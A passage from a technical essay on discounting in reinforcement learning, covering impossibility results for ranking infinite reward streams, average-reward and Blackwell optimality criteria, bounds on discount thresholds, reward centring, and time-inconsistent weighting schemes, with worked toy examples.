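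This took finitely many swaps, so the rearranged stream is exactly as good as x. As N grows, the rearranged streams approach y, so by continuity y is also exactly as good as x. But y has more reward than x at the first date and no less at any other date, so by strong Pareto y is better than x, which is a contradiction.

This kind of continuity axiom assumes that small changes spread over distant dates stop mattering. Under it, N losses of 1/N count as negligible once each one is small, but with equal weights they always add up to 1. Anyone who weights all dates equally therefore has a good reason to reject the axiom.

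Basu and Mitra showed that a numerical score is impossible even without continuity. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a reward of 1 at date n if qₙ is below r, and 0 otherwise. Turning one of the 0s in x(r) into a 1 must raise its score, which leaves a gap between the old and new scores. If s is larger than r, then x(s) has infinitely many more 1s than x(r). After swapping at most two of its rewards, which doesn't change its score, x(s) has at least as much reward as the improved x(r) at every date and more at some, so it scores higher. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score can exist.

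Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extend this result to overtaking, showing that no way of giving every stream a real-valued score preserves the overtaking criterion's ranking. This matters for reinforcement learning because its usual algorithms estimate a number for each state.

A complete ranking without a score does exist. As Zame explains, Svensson's proof starts by placing y above x if swapping finitely many rewards in y gives it at least as much as x at every date and more at some. This leaves many pairs unranked, but Edward Szpilrajn proved that a partial ranking like this one can always be extended to a complete one. His theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking.

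Lauwers describes another construction, which uses a free ultrafilter to label every set of dates "large" or "small". Finite sets are small, exactly one of any set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and any set that contains a large one is large. Stream x is at least as good as y if the dates at which x's running total is level or ahead form a large set. This rule ranks every pair. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the stream starting with 1 wins if the odd dates are large, and the two tie if the even dates are large. For the pair whose lead keeps switching, either stream could win or they could tie, depending on the labels. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a labelling exists, but nobody can specify one completely. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, finds that extending anonymity as far as possible without contradicting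 Pareto also requires free ultrafilters.

Zame shows that the axiom of choice is unavoidable here by proving that no ranking of this kind is measurable. Suppose we draw every reward in two streams at random between 0 and 1. If the ranking were measurable, the first stream would rank above the second with some definite probability, and by symmetry the reverse would be equally likely. Finite swaps don't affect the ranking, so the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law would make each probability either 0 or 1. They can't both be 1, so both would be 0 and almost every pair would tie. In particular, almost all streams would tie with some fixed stream.

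Zame then takes a set of streams that has probability above one half and leaves room for a small increase at every date. Adding these increases produces another set with the same probability. By weak Pareto, each improved stream is better than its original, so if the original ties with the fixed stream, the improved one doesn't. The original streams that tie and their improved versions therefore form two sets that don't overlap, yet each has probability above one half, which is impossible.

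Set theory that replaces the axiom of choice with a weaker axiom, called dependent choice, cannot prove that non-measurable sets of real numbers exist. It therefore cannot prove that a ranking of this kind exists. According to Zame, dependent choice is enough for almost all of formal economics.

Zame also claimed that any ranking satisfying finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* disproves this with a ranking, again based on the axiom of choice, that puts almost every pair in strict order. The theorems about measurability and definability still stand. Under the new ranking, the probability that one random stream ranks above another is undefined, and the only bounds that can be put on it are 0 and 1.

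Lauwers shows that a complete ranking would produce a non-Ramsey set, another object that set theory with only dependent choice cannot prove to exist. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. His result needs at least the intermediate form of Pareto. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, weak Pareto requires only that the stream of all 1s beat the stream of all 0s. As Zame notes, an explicit ranking can satisfy this by putting the stream of all 1s at the top and ranking all the others equally.

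These theorems all concern rankings of every possible stream, but an agent only has to compare the streams its policies can produce. The overtaking criterion has an explicit definition and settles the pump problem, although it leaves other pairs unranked. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent can also look for a Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

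### How axioms lead to discounting

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) derived impatience from other requirements. As HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains, he started from a planner's ranking of endless consumption plans and used numbers only to represent their order. His axioms include continuity and sensitivity, the latter meaning that a change in the first period can matter. They also include stationarity, which means that if two plans have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which plan is better. Another axiom rules out certain interactions between consumption at different dates. None of these axioms explicitly requires a preference for early rewards, but Koopmans proved that together they imply impatience for broad classes of plans.

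A special case shows how. With a stronger assumption of independence between dates, the score of a stream can take the form

U(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = r₁ + β × U(r₂, r₃, …)

where β is a positive number. If every reward is 1, the rest of the stream is the same as the whole, so U = 1 + βU. If β = 1, no finite U satisfies this equation. If β is greater than 1, the solution is negative, which puts a stream of 1s below a stream of 0s. So β has to be below 1, simply because every endless stream needs a finite score and more reward has to be better.

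Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what axioms imply for an agent that acts under uncertainty. The agent ranks prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. Pitis assumes that these preferences don't depend on the date or on earlier history, and then adds seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which give each prospect a finite utility and rank gambles by their average utility. Another makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from its starting state. The remaining two concern time:

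- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks its future policies in the same way just before and just after it takes an action.
- **Horizon continuity:** if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

From these axioms, Pitis derives a version of the Bellman equation:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × average of U(s′, Π)

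The agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy Π from the next state s′. By dynamic consistency, its utilities before and after the action rank future policies the same way. Two expected-utility scales that rank all gambles identically can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is the reward R, and the multiplier is the discount factor Γ, which can vary with the state and action.

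Pitis illustrates why this matters with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. The following figures reproduce Pitis's result. Jumping down from the middle path has a utility of 80 if the agent jumps at once and 70 if it waits one step. Jumping down twice in a row from the high path has a utility of 70 if the agent starts at once and 60 if it waits one step first.

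With a fixed γ of 0.9, one step on the middle path must give a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and one on the high path must give 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on these paths for ever is then worth −20 and −30, so the middle path scores higher although the agent prefers the high one. Changing γ doesn't help, because with these utilities the middle path always scores exactly 10 more. Giving each path its own discount factor solves the problem. A reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 on the middle path, with a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 on the high path, reproduce all the utilities.

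The mistake doesn't affect the best policy. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the correct optimal policy and the correct optimal values. But an agent that can't find the best policy might have to choose between two inferior ones, and a fixed γ could make it pick the worse one.

The multiplier Γ can also exceed 1 for a while. An agent might alternate between two states with factors of 1.2 and 0.7. A reward one step away could then count for more than an immediate one, but each round trip would multiply later rewards by 0.84, so their weight would shrink in the long run. Richard Meyer and Epstein (1983) had earlier reached a similar equation but limited the factor to 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of events has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same step for ever. Pitis objects that some sequences can't happen. A chess program,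 for instance, never has to evaluate a game in which someone plays the same opening pawn move for ever.

### Which axioms a defender of equal weight would reject

A defender of equal weight would answer Koopmans by rejecting continuity and, with it, the requirement that every stream have a finite score. The defender can keep stationarity, which the overtaking criterion satisfies because removing the same first reward from two streams leaves the difference between their running totals unchanged. To keep strong Pareto and finite anonymity, the defender must then either leave some pairs of streams unranked or accept a complete ranking that nobody can describe. Leaving some pairs unranked seems better, because a designer couldn't write down the complete ranking for an agent to follow.

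A defender of undiscounted sums would answer Pitis by rejecting horizon continuity for tasks that never end. The agent that works to earn its holidays breaks this axiom, because its total reward grows the later it stops working but is 0 if it never stops. An undiscounted sum satisfies all seven axioms in tasks that are certain to end, so the defender doesn't need to reject any of them there.

With Γ = 1, even a neglected pump has no finite utility. To handle the pump, the defender therefore has to reject both horizon continuity and the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a small enough chance of a much better prospect isn't worth a certain loss. Under the overtaking criterion, applied to expected running totals, an agent would give up a certain reward of any size for the earlier pump with a one-in-a-billion chance of running for ever.

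## Average reward and discount factors close to one

An agent can weight every hour equally and still work with finite numbers if it divides its total reward by the number of hours. A policy's average reward, or gain, is its long-run reward per step:

g = limit as n → ∞ of (expected total reward over n steps) / n

If the agent never cleans the pump, it ends up earning 1 an hour, so g = 1. If it cleans whenever the pump is clogged, the pump runs clear for ten hours on average and then needs an hour of cleaning. The agent earns an average of 10 × 2 − 5 = 15 per eleven-hour cycle, so g = 15/11, or about 1.36. Cleaning therefore has the higher average reward, and the agent can determine this without a discount factor or a comparison of infinite totals.

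### Average reward and bias

The average is the same whether the pump starts clear or clogged, but the bias h(s) differs. The bias is the total by which a policy's rewards from state s exceed or fall short of its long-run average. If the agent never cleans, a clear pump earns 1 more per hour than the average for about ten hours, so its bias is 10, while a clogged pump has a bias of 0. If the agent cleans whenever the pump is clogged, the biases are about 0.58 for a clear pump and −5.79 for a clogged one. The gap of 6.36 is the penalty of 5 for cleaning plus the 1.36 that the policy earns in an average hour.

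Under the best policy, the average and the bias satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation:

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

The discount factor no longer appears, and g is the average reward per step. For a clogged pump, waiting an hour scores 1 − 5.79 = −4.79, and cleaning scores −5 + 0.58 = −4.42. Cleaning is better by 0.36, so each hour of delay loses that much reward.

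This form of the equation assumes that the best achievable average is the same from every state, which is false if the agent can make a mistake it can never undo. The equation is also harder to solve than the discounted one. It still holds if the same number is added to every h, so it determines only the differences in h between states. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that without γ the right-hand side is also no longer a contraction, so an algorithm that repeatedly applies it may never converge.

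### What the average leaves out

Changing any finite number of rewards leaves the average unchanged, because a fixed amount divided by n shrinks to zero as n grows. If the agent leaves a clogged pump alone for 1,000 hours before it starts cleaning, it loses about 364 in expected reward, but its average is still 15/11. Even an endless series of losses can leave the average unchanged if the losses become rare enough. An agent that loses 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on loses about √n over n steps, so its loss per step shrinks to zero even though its total loss is infinite.

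An agent that maximises the average would still give up a single certain reward, however large, for the pump that has a one-in-a-billion chance of running for ever, as it would under overtaking. The pump has a tiny but positive expected average, and a single reward adds nothing to the long-run average.

Average reward cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones in tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher note that every policy that reaches a terminal state, where rewards stop, has an average reward of 0. A chess program that always wins would therefore have the same average as one that always loses.

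### From the average to Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell's 1962 work on discounting contains a formula that shows how to repair the average. When γ is close to 1, the discounted value of a policy splits into three parts:

v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

The remainder e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. For a clogged pump that the agent cleans whenever necessary, with γ = 0.99, the first two terms are 136.4 and −5.8. Their sum, 130.6, is within 0.01 of the exact value.

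As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit. A policy with a higher average therefore ends up with a higher discounted value, whatever its bias. If two policies have the same average, the one with the higher bias ends up ahead. If the biases are equal too, the remainder decides. Dewanto and Gallagher give the full expansion, which is easier to read in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ:

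v(s) = (1 + ρ) × [ g/ρ + h(s) + ρh₁(s) + ρ²h₂(s) + … ]

In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned these terms into a ladder of criteria, numbered from n = −1. A policy meets criterion n if, for every other policy and every starting state,

limit as γ → 1 of (its discounted value − the other policy's discounted value) / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0

| Criterion | Term it compares | Example of a pair that it separates |
|---|---|---|
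| n = −1 (average) | g | 2, 2, 2, 2, … beats 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| n = 0 (bias) | h | 2, 0, 2, 0, … beats 0, 2, 0, 2, … |
| n = 1 | h₁ | 2, 0, 0, 0, … beats 1, 1, 0, 0, … |
| Blackwell optimality | all of them | any two streams whose discounted values differ for γ close to 1 |

A later term matters only if policies tie on all the earlier ones. Veinott showed that a policy that meets every criterion is Blackwell optimal, and that in a problem with finitely many states, checking about as many criteria as there are states is enough.

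The alternating streams in the table come from Schneckenreither (2020), *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*. Both streams average 1. The first stream's running surplus over that average switches between 1 and 0, so its bias is the midpoint, 0.5. The other stream's bias is −0.5. The stream whose rewards start earlier therefore has the higher bias, and the catching-up criterion also ranks it higher.

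Dewanto and Gallagher use a small problem of the n = 1 type, in which both policies earn a total of 2 and then nothing. With rewards of 2 then 0 for one policy and 1 then 1 for the other, the discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ. The difference of 1 − γ vanishes as γ approaches 1, but dividing it by 1 − γ gives 1, so the policy with the earlier reward is better under the n = 1 criterion.

Someone who thinks that all dates deserve equal weight has no reason to agree, because the two streams contain the same total. In tasks that end, the bias criterion is equivalent to maximising the plain sum. Blackwell optimality adds to this criterion by using timing to break ties. This impatience is very weak, since it can never outweigh a difference in average or bias, but it is not strictly neutral between dates.

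### A robot with two loops

Schneckenreither adapts another example from an earlier paper by Mahadevan. A robot stands at a junction and can go round a printer loop or a mail loop. The printer loop takes five steps and pays 5 on the last one. The mail loop takes ten steps and pays 20 on the last one. The averages are 1 and 2, so the mail loop is twice as good in the long run. (Schneckenreither's text gives the mail reward as 10, but both loops would then average 1, and every discount factor would favour the printer.)

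A robot that goes round the same loop for ever has a discounted value at the junction of

printer: 5γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵)
mail: 20γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the mail loop is better when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵, which means γ⁵ > 1/3. The break-even discount factor is 3^(−1/5), about 0.803. With γ = 0.75, the printer loop is worth 2.07 and the mail loop 1.59. With γ = 0.9, the printer loop is worth 8.0 and the mail loop 11.9.

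The break-even point depends on details that a designer may not know. If both loops were a hundred times longer, with the same rewards at the end, the break-even point would rise to about 0.998. With the original lengths but a mail reward of only 11, it would be about 0.964, and it would approach 1 as the mail reward fell towards 10. The mail loop has the higher average reward in all of these cases.

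### How close to one is close enough

The break-even discount factor is a Blackwell threshold. Above it, every policy that maximizes the discounted sum is also Blackwell optimal and therefore has the highest possible average reward. Cleaning the pump lowers reward by 6 now and adds an expected discounted reward of γ + 0.9γ² + 0.81γ³ + … = γ/(1 − 0.9γ) later. The loss and the gain are equal when γ = 0.9375, so an agent with any higher discount factor cleans the pump.

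Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the reason in three steps:

1. For a fixed policy, the discounted values solve a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients. Each value is therefore one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is also a ratio of polynomials. Either it is always zero, or it is zero at only finitely many values of γ.
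3. The problem has finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and some policy of this kind is always optimal. So there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two of them change places. Above it, the ranking stays the same.

The argument fails when there are infinitely many states. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, note that Blackwell optimal policies may not exist in this case without further assumptions. The button whose reward grows the longer the agent waits is an example, because the best time to press keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

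It might seem that a designer could find the threshold by raising γ until the best policy stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik show with an example why this is unsafe. An agent chooses once between three actions:

- Action 1 pays 1 immediately.
- Action 2 pays 6 after one step and −8 after two.
- Action 3 pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two.

Action 1 is best when γ is below 1/4, action 2 is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and action 1 is best again above 1/2, except that action 3 ties with it at exactly 3/4. A designer who tried 0.1 and then 0.2 would see no change and might stop, even though action 2 is best at 0.4. An algorithm run at γ = 3/4 could return action 3, which is worse than action 1 at every other discount factor above 1/2, so the threshold is 3/4 even though action 1 is optimal from 1/2 onward. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's,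 often overlooked this distinction. They also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises.

A safer method is to calculate a discount factor that is guaranteed to be above the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik do this for any finite problem with rational rewards and probabilities, without assumptions about how its states connect. Their bound uses the fact that the threshold and 1 are both roots of a polynomial whose coefficients, after scaling, are whole numbers of limited size. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the threshold must be at least some minimum distance below 1.

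The earliest bound of this kind, according to Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, came from Andersson and Miltersen in 2009 and covers two-player games that include these one-agent problems as a special case. Allamigeon and colleagues improve greatly on both bounds. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, and they write the polynomials in terms of the interest rate ρ instead of γ. Both changes make the polynomials simpler. For a problem with S states, whole-number rewards no larger in size than W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, the threshold's interest rate is at least

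1 / [ 4 × W × M^(S−1) × C ]

where C is the number of ways to choose half of S + 1 objects, rounding the half down. The pump has S = 2, W = 5, M = 10 and C = 3, so an interest rate below 1/600 is certain to be low enough. The table compares the two bounds with the pump's true threshold.

| | Discount factor | 1/(1 − γ), in hours |
|---|---|---|
| True threshold | 0.9375 | 16 |
| Bound from Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.9983 | 601 |
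| Bound from Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The 2023 bound is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1, but a computer could easily solve the pump problem with the 2026 bound. The new bound still worsens exponentially with the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that this is largely unavoidable.

In one of their hard cases, turned into a problem of earning reward, an agent can do nothing for a reward of 0 or make an attempt for a reward of −1. The attempt succeeds if nine steps in a row go right, each with a probability of 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. After a success, the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. Attempting has an average reward of 1 and doing nothing has an average of 0, so attempting is clearly the better policy. The problem has only ten states, but its threshold discount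 factor is about 1 − 10⁻⁹, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.999999 would never make an attempt.

The difficulty comes from cycles. Without cycles, a task with ten states gives the agent at most ten rewards. If none has magnitude above 1, the discounted total differs from the plain total by at most 45 × (1 − γ), which is 0.045 when γ = 0.999. The designer can therefore choose γ from the number of states alone. But when failures return the agent to the start, it may wait arbitrarily long for its reward. For any fixed γ below 1, making success less likely at each step produces another ten-state problem in which the agent never tries. Raising γ far enough closes the gap in any one problem, but no single value below 1 is high enough for all ten-state problems.

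All of these bounds also require the exact probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start. Setting γ very close to 1 as a precaution can also fail. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that rounding errors can then hide the terms beyond the average and the bias, so an algorithm may not find a Blackwell optimal policy even though γ is above the threshold.

### Is discounted learning an optimisation problem?

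Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and several co-authors argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) that discounting has a deeper flaw in continuing tasks. An optimisation problem consists of a set of possible solutions and a function that gives each one a score. Discounted reinforcement learning usually doesn't give each policy a single score. It gives a policy a separate value in each state, and counts the policy as optimal if its value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

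This works when the agent can follow any policy, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that a single policy is best in every state. But an agent that relies on an approximation, such as a neural network, can represent only some policies, and usually not the best one. Of the policies it can represent, one may be better than another in some states and worse in others.

For example, suppose an agent alternates between rooms A and B, but its sensors can't tell them apart, so it has to take the same action in both. Going left earns 5 in room A and 0 in room B. Going right earns 2 in either room. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

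| Policy | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 6.67 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Always right | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Left is better from room A and right is better from room B, so neither policy is optimal. An agent that could tell the rooms apart would go left in A and right in B, and would do better than either policy whichever room it started in.

The natural remedy is to combine the values into one score by taking a weighted average over states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time the agent spends in state s, and let V be the average of its discounted values with these weights. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy says that each value is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

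V = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ × Σ d(s) Σ p(s′ | s) v(s′)

The first sum is the average reward g. In the other, the weights d(s) describe where the agent is now, and the probabilities p move it on by one step. Long-run shares stay the same from one step to the next, so this sum is V again. Therefore V = g + γV, and

V = g/(1 − γ)

The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. In the example, the scores are (6.67 + 3.33)/2 = 5 and 4, which are the averages, 2.5 and 2, each divided by 0.5. Naik and colleagues add that the same is true of any other fixed weights over time that have a finite sum.

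The two-loop robot's choice still depends on γ because the robot compares the loops' values at the junction, not their averages over all positions. With γ = 0.5, the printer loop has a value of about 0.32 at the junction and the mail loop about 0.04, so the robot goes to the printer. Averaged over all the positions on each loop, the values are 2 for the printer and 4 for the mail. The mail is ten steps away from the junction, but the average also includes the position just before the mail, where the value is about 20. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest value in the agent's current state rather than maximising the average over visited states, so γ still changes their result.

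One reply to Naik and colleagues is that a designer can score each policy by its discounted value from the agent's starting state, or by that value averaged over a probability distribution of starting states. This gives every policy a single number, and maximising it is an ordinary optimisation problem. They discuss this option and reject it because it gives too much importance to the beginning of the agent's life. In a continuing task, the agent may never see its starting state again.

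The two-room example gives this objection some support. If the agent starts in room B with γ = 0.5, going right has the higher starting-state score, 4 against 3.33. The agent then earns 2 a step for ever instead of 2.5 because it started in room B. One step later it is in room A, where the same calculation would give going left the higher score. With a γ above 2/3, going left scores higher from both rooms and the conflict disappears.

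But the objection is about which objective is suitable, and the paper's title claims that there is no objective at all. Whether a starting-state score is suitable depends on what γ is for. If γ is an interest rate, the pump's owner wants to maximise the discounted value from today, and early rewards should count for more. If γ is only there to keep the sums finite, there is no reason for the first few steps to matter so much, and the average is the better choice. Naik and colleagues therefore make a good case against using discounting just to keep the sums finite, but a weak one against using it as an interest rate.

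Average reward also has limits as a way to rank policies. If an environment has two regions and the agent can never cross between them, a policy can have a different average in each. One policy can then be better in one region and worse in the other, so the designer again needs weights for the starting states. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. They also say that an optimal representable policy always exists under average reward, which isn't quite right. If the approximation gives every action a nonzero probability, policies may get closer and closer to the best average without any of them reaching it.

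### Learning to maximise the average

In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, Anton Schwartz (1993) argued that people used discounting because they mistakenly thought it was necessary. He developed R-learning, an early algorithm for undiscounted learning. It is modelled on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state. Schwartz reported that R-learning did much better than Q-learning in some simple cases.

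Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, describes a more recent algorithm of this kind, differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton published in 2021. After each step the agent compares what happened with what it expected. In ordinary Q-learning, the error is

δ = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward and the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state s′. Differential Q-learning drops γ and subtracts an estimate R̄ of the average reward:

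δ = R − R̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The agent then adds a small fraction of δ to both Q(s, a) and R̄. Suppose the pump agent's estimates are 1.2 for the average reward, −6 for cleaning a clogged pump and 0 for running a clear one. It cleans the pump and receives −5, so δ = −5 − 1.2 + 0 + 6 = −0.2, and its estimates for the average reward and for cleaning a clogged pump both fall slightly. With the correct average of 1.36 and the correct gap of 6.36 between the two states, δ would be 0.

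Updating R̄ with δ makes it approach the average reward of the policy that the agent is trying to learn. Setting R̄ to the average of the rewards so far would be simpler, but that would measure the agent's exploratory behaviour, because while it is learning, the agent sometimes tries inferior actions to find out what they do.

Reward centring uses the same idea but keeps the discount factor. The agent subtracts R̄ from each reward and otherwise runs an ordinary discounted algorithm. This removes the g/(1 − γ) term from every value. Naik's example is a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 once per round, for an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary discounted values are about 101, 100 and 99, so a learner whose estimates start at zero has to raise them all to around 100 before the small differences between states become clear. After centring, the values are about 1, 0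 and −1, and they stay close to this however high γ is.

Naik, Wan, Tomar and Sutton tested the method in 2024. According to Naik's account, Q-learning with centring remained stable at high discount factors in three tasks, which used a table of values, a linear approximation and a non-linear approximation respectively. It was also less sensitive to adding a constant to all the rewards. These results address the problem that learning becomes unstable when the discount factor is close to 1. They don't address the other obstacle to using such a factor, which is that nobody knows how close to 1 it needs to be.

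Schneckenreither's algorithm also subtracts the average reward, then uses two discount factors to apply further criteria from Veinott's hierarchy. In the example with the alternating streams, an agent that normally receives 2, 0, 2, 0, … could take the other loop for one round and receive 0, 2, 2, 0, …. This changes neither the average nor the bias, and the discounted loss is only 2 × (1 − γ). In Schneckenreither's test, the learned values of the two actions were nearly equal with γ = 0.999, at 0.493 and 0.492, but were 0.555 and 0.145 with γ = 0.8. The algorithm therefore uses the high discount factor to discard actions with a lower average or bias, and the low one to choose between those that remain. The test problems were all small, and Schneckenreither reports that the algorithm found the optimal policy in all three sets, including one about admitting customers to a queue, whereas standard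 discounted learning did not.

Naik's lecture ends with the claim that every reinforcement learning algorithm will benefit from reward centring. This may be true of continuing tasks, where subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all discounted values by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. In tasks that end, the subtraction can change the best policy. For example, the maze robot that receives 1 for escaping has no reason to hurry under an undiscounted sum. If the agent subtracts 0.01 from the reward at every step, the robot does better by escaping sooner. If the exit is more than 100 steps away, it would do better to end the episode in some other way, if possible.

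## Fixed, sliding and growing horizons

Equal weights and geometric weights are only two of the ways to combine rewards from different dates. In general, an agent at step k can give the reward at step t any weight w(k, t) and maximise the expected value of

V(k) = w(k, k) × r(k) + w(k, k+1) × r(k+1) + w(k, k+2) × r(k+2) + …

In Samuelson's formula, the weights depend only on the delay, t − k. Other formulas use weights that depend only on the date t, so a reward at step 500 has the same weight whether the agent is at step 1 or step 499. This difference largely determines whether the agent is time-consistent, meaning that it still wants to follow its earlier plan if it has learned nothing unexpected.

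The weights also determine how far ahead the agent looks, which can change with its age k. The ε-effective horizon from earlier then becomes the smallest h for which

w(k, k+h) + w(k, k+h+1) + … ≤ ε × [ w(k, k) + w(k, k+1) + … ]

The table uses ε = ½, as Hutter does in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number t.

| Weighting | w(k, t) for t ≥ k | Effective horizon at step k | Time-consistent? |
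|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2, which shrinks with age | Yes |
| Sliding window of h steps (h ≥ 2) | 1 for the next h steps, including the present one, then 0 | h/2, constant | No |
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ), constant | Yes |
| Power law | t^(−α), with α > 1 | about (2^(1/(α−1)) − 1) × k, which is k when α = 2 | Yes |
| Hutter's universal discount | 2^(−K(t)) | grows faster than any computable function of k | Yes |

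In the introduction to the same paper, Hutter gives the geometric horizon as roughly ln(1/γ), and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* has the same expression. This must be a slip, because the horizon would be 0.01 steps when γ = 0.99 and would shrink as the agent became more patient. The time scale should be 1/ln(1/γ), which is 99.5 steps when γ = 0.99 and close to the usual approximation, 1/(1 − γ). Hutter's table of discounts has the correct half-weight horizon, which is the half-life given earlier.

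### The plan that always moves

An agent with a sliding window counts the next h rewards equally and ignores all later ones. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work similarly, and they usually estimate how good the last position they reach is.

Hutter shows how badly this can fail, using the button from earlier, which gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if the agent first presses it at step k. Suppose the window is two steps long. At step 2, pressing at once gives 1/2 and waiting one step gives 2/3, so the agent waits, planning to press at step 3. At step 3, the window now includes step 4. Pressing at once gives 2/3 and waiting gives 3/4, so the agent waits again. Since k/(k + 1) is always larger than (k − 1)/k, the agent waits at every step, always planning to press at the next one, and earns nothing.

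A longer window doesn't help, because with a window of 1,000 steps the agent always plans to press 999 steps later. Unlike the lazy immortal agents, it always has a best time to press, but it abandons the plan before that time comes. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 presses when it planned to.

Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an example of the worst behaviour that time inconsistency can cause. They add that serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

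### Changing one's mind about 100 and 110

Time inconsistency can arise without a sharp cut-off. Economists often describe human choices with hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κd), where d is the delay and a larger κ makes the agent more impatient. With κ = 0.2 and delays in days, an agent on day 0 prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30, since their discounted values are about 15.3 and 14.3. On day 30, the same agent prefers the immediate 100, because the 110 due the next day has a discounted value of about 91.7.

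| Day of the decision | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 |
| 25 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 |
| 30 | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 110. On day 25 it is indifferent, and on day 30 it takes the 100, even though the offer is still 10 per cent more for waiting one extra day. That extra day reduces the weight by 2.8 per cent when viewed from day 0 (from 1/7 to 1/7.2), but by 17 per cent when viewed from day 30 (from 1 to 1/1.2). A geometric agent would reduce the weight by the same percentage whenever it compared the two rewards, so it would never switch.

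*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites experiments in which many people reversed their preference in this way between $100 and $110. Their later paper gives an example with a larger gap between the amounts, where many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. The same κ of 0.2 reproduces this reversal, since $50 three weeks away is worth only about $9.60 now.

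The same hyperbolic weights can also describe an agent that doesn't know its hazard rate, but such an agent learns about the rate by surviving. For an agent that simply cares less about later rewards, another drawback is that the weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so an endless stream of equal rewards has no finite value. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1 + κd to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite but doesn't stop the preferences from reversing.

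### Which weights are time-consistent

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem gives the exact condition. Weights are time-consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

w(k, t) = αₖ × w(1, t) for every t ≥ k

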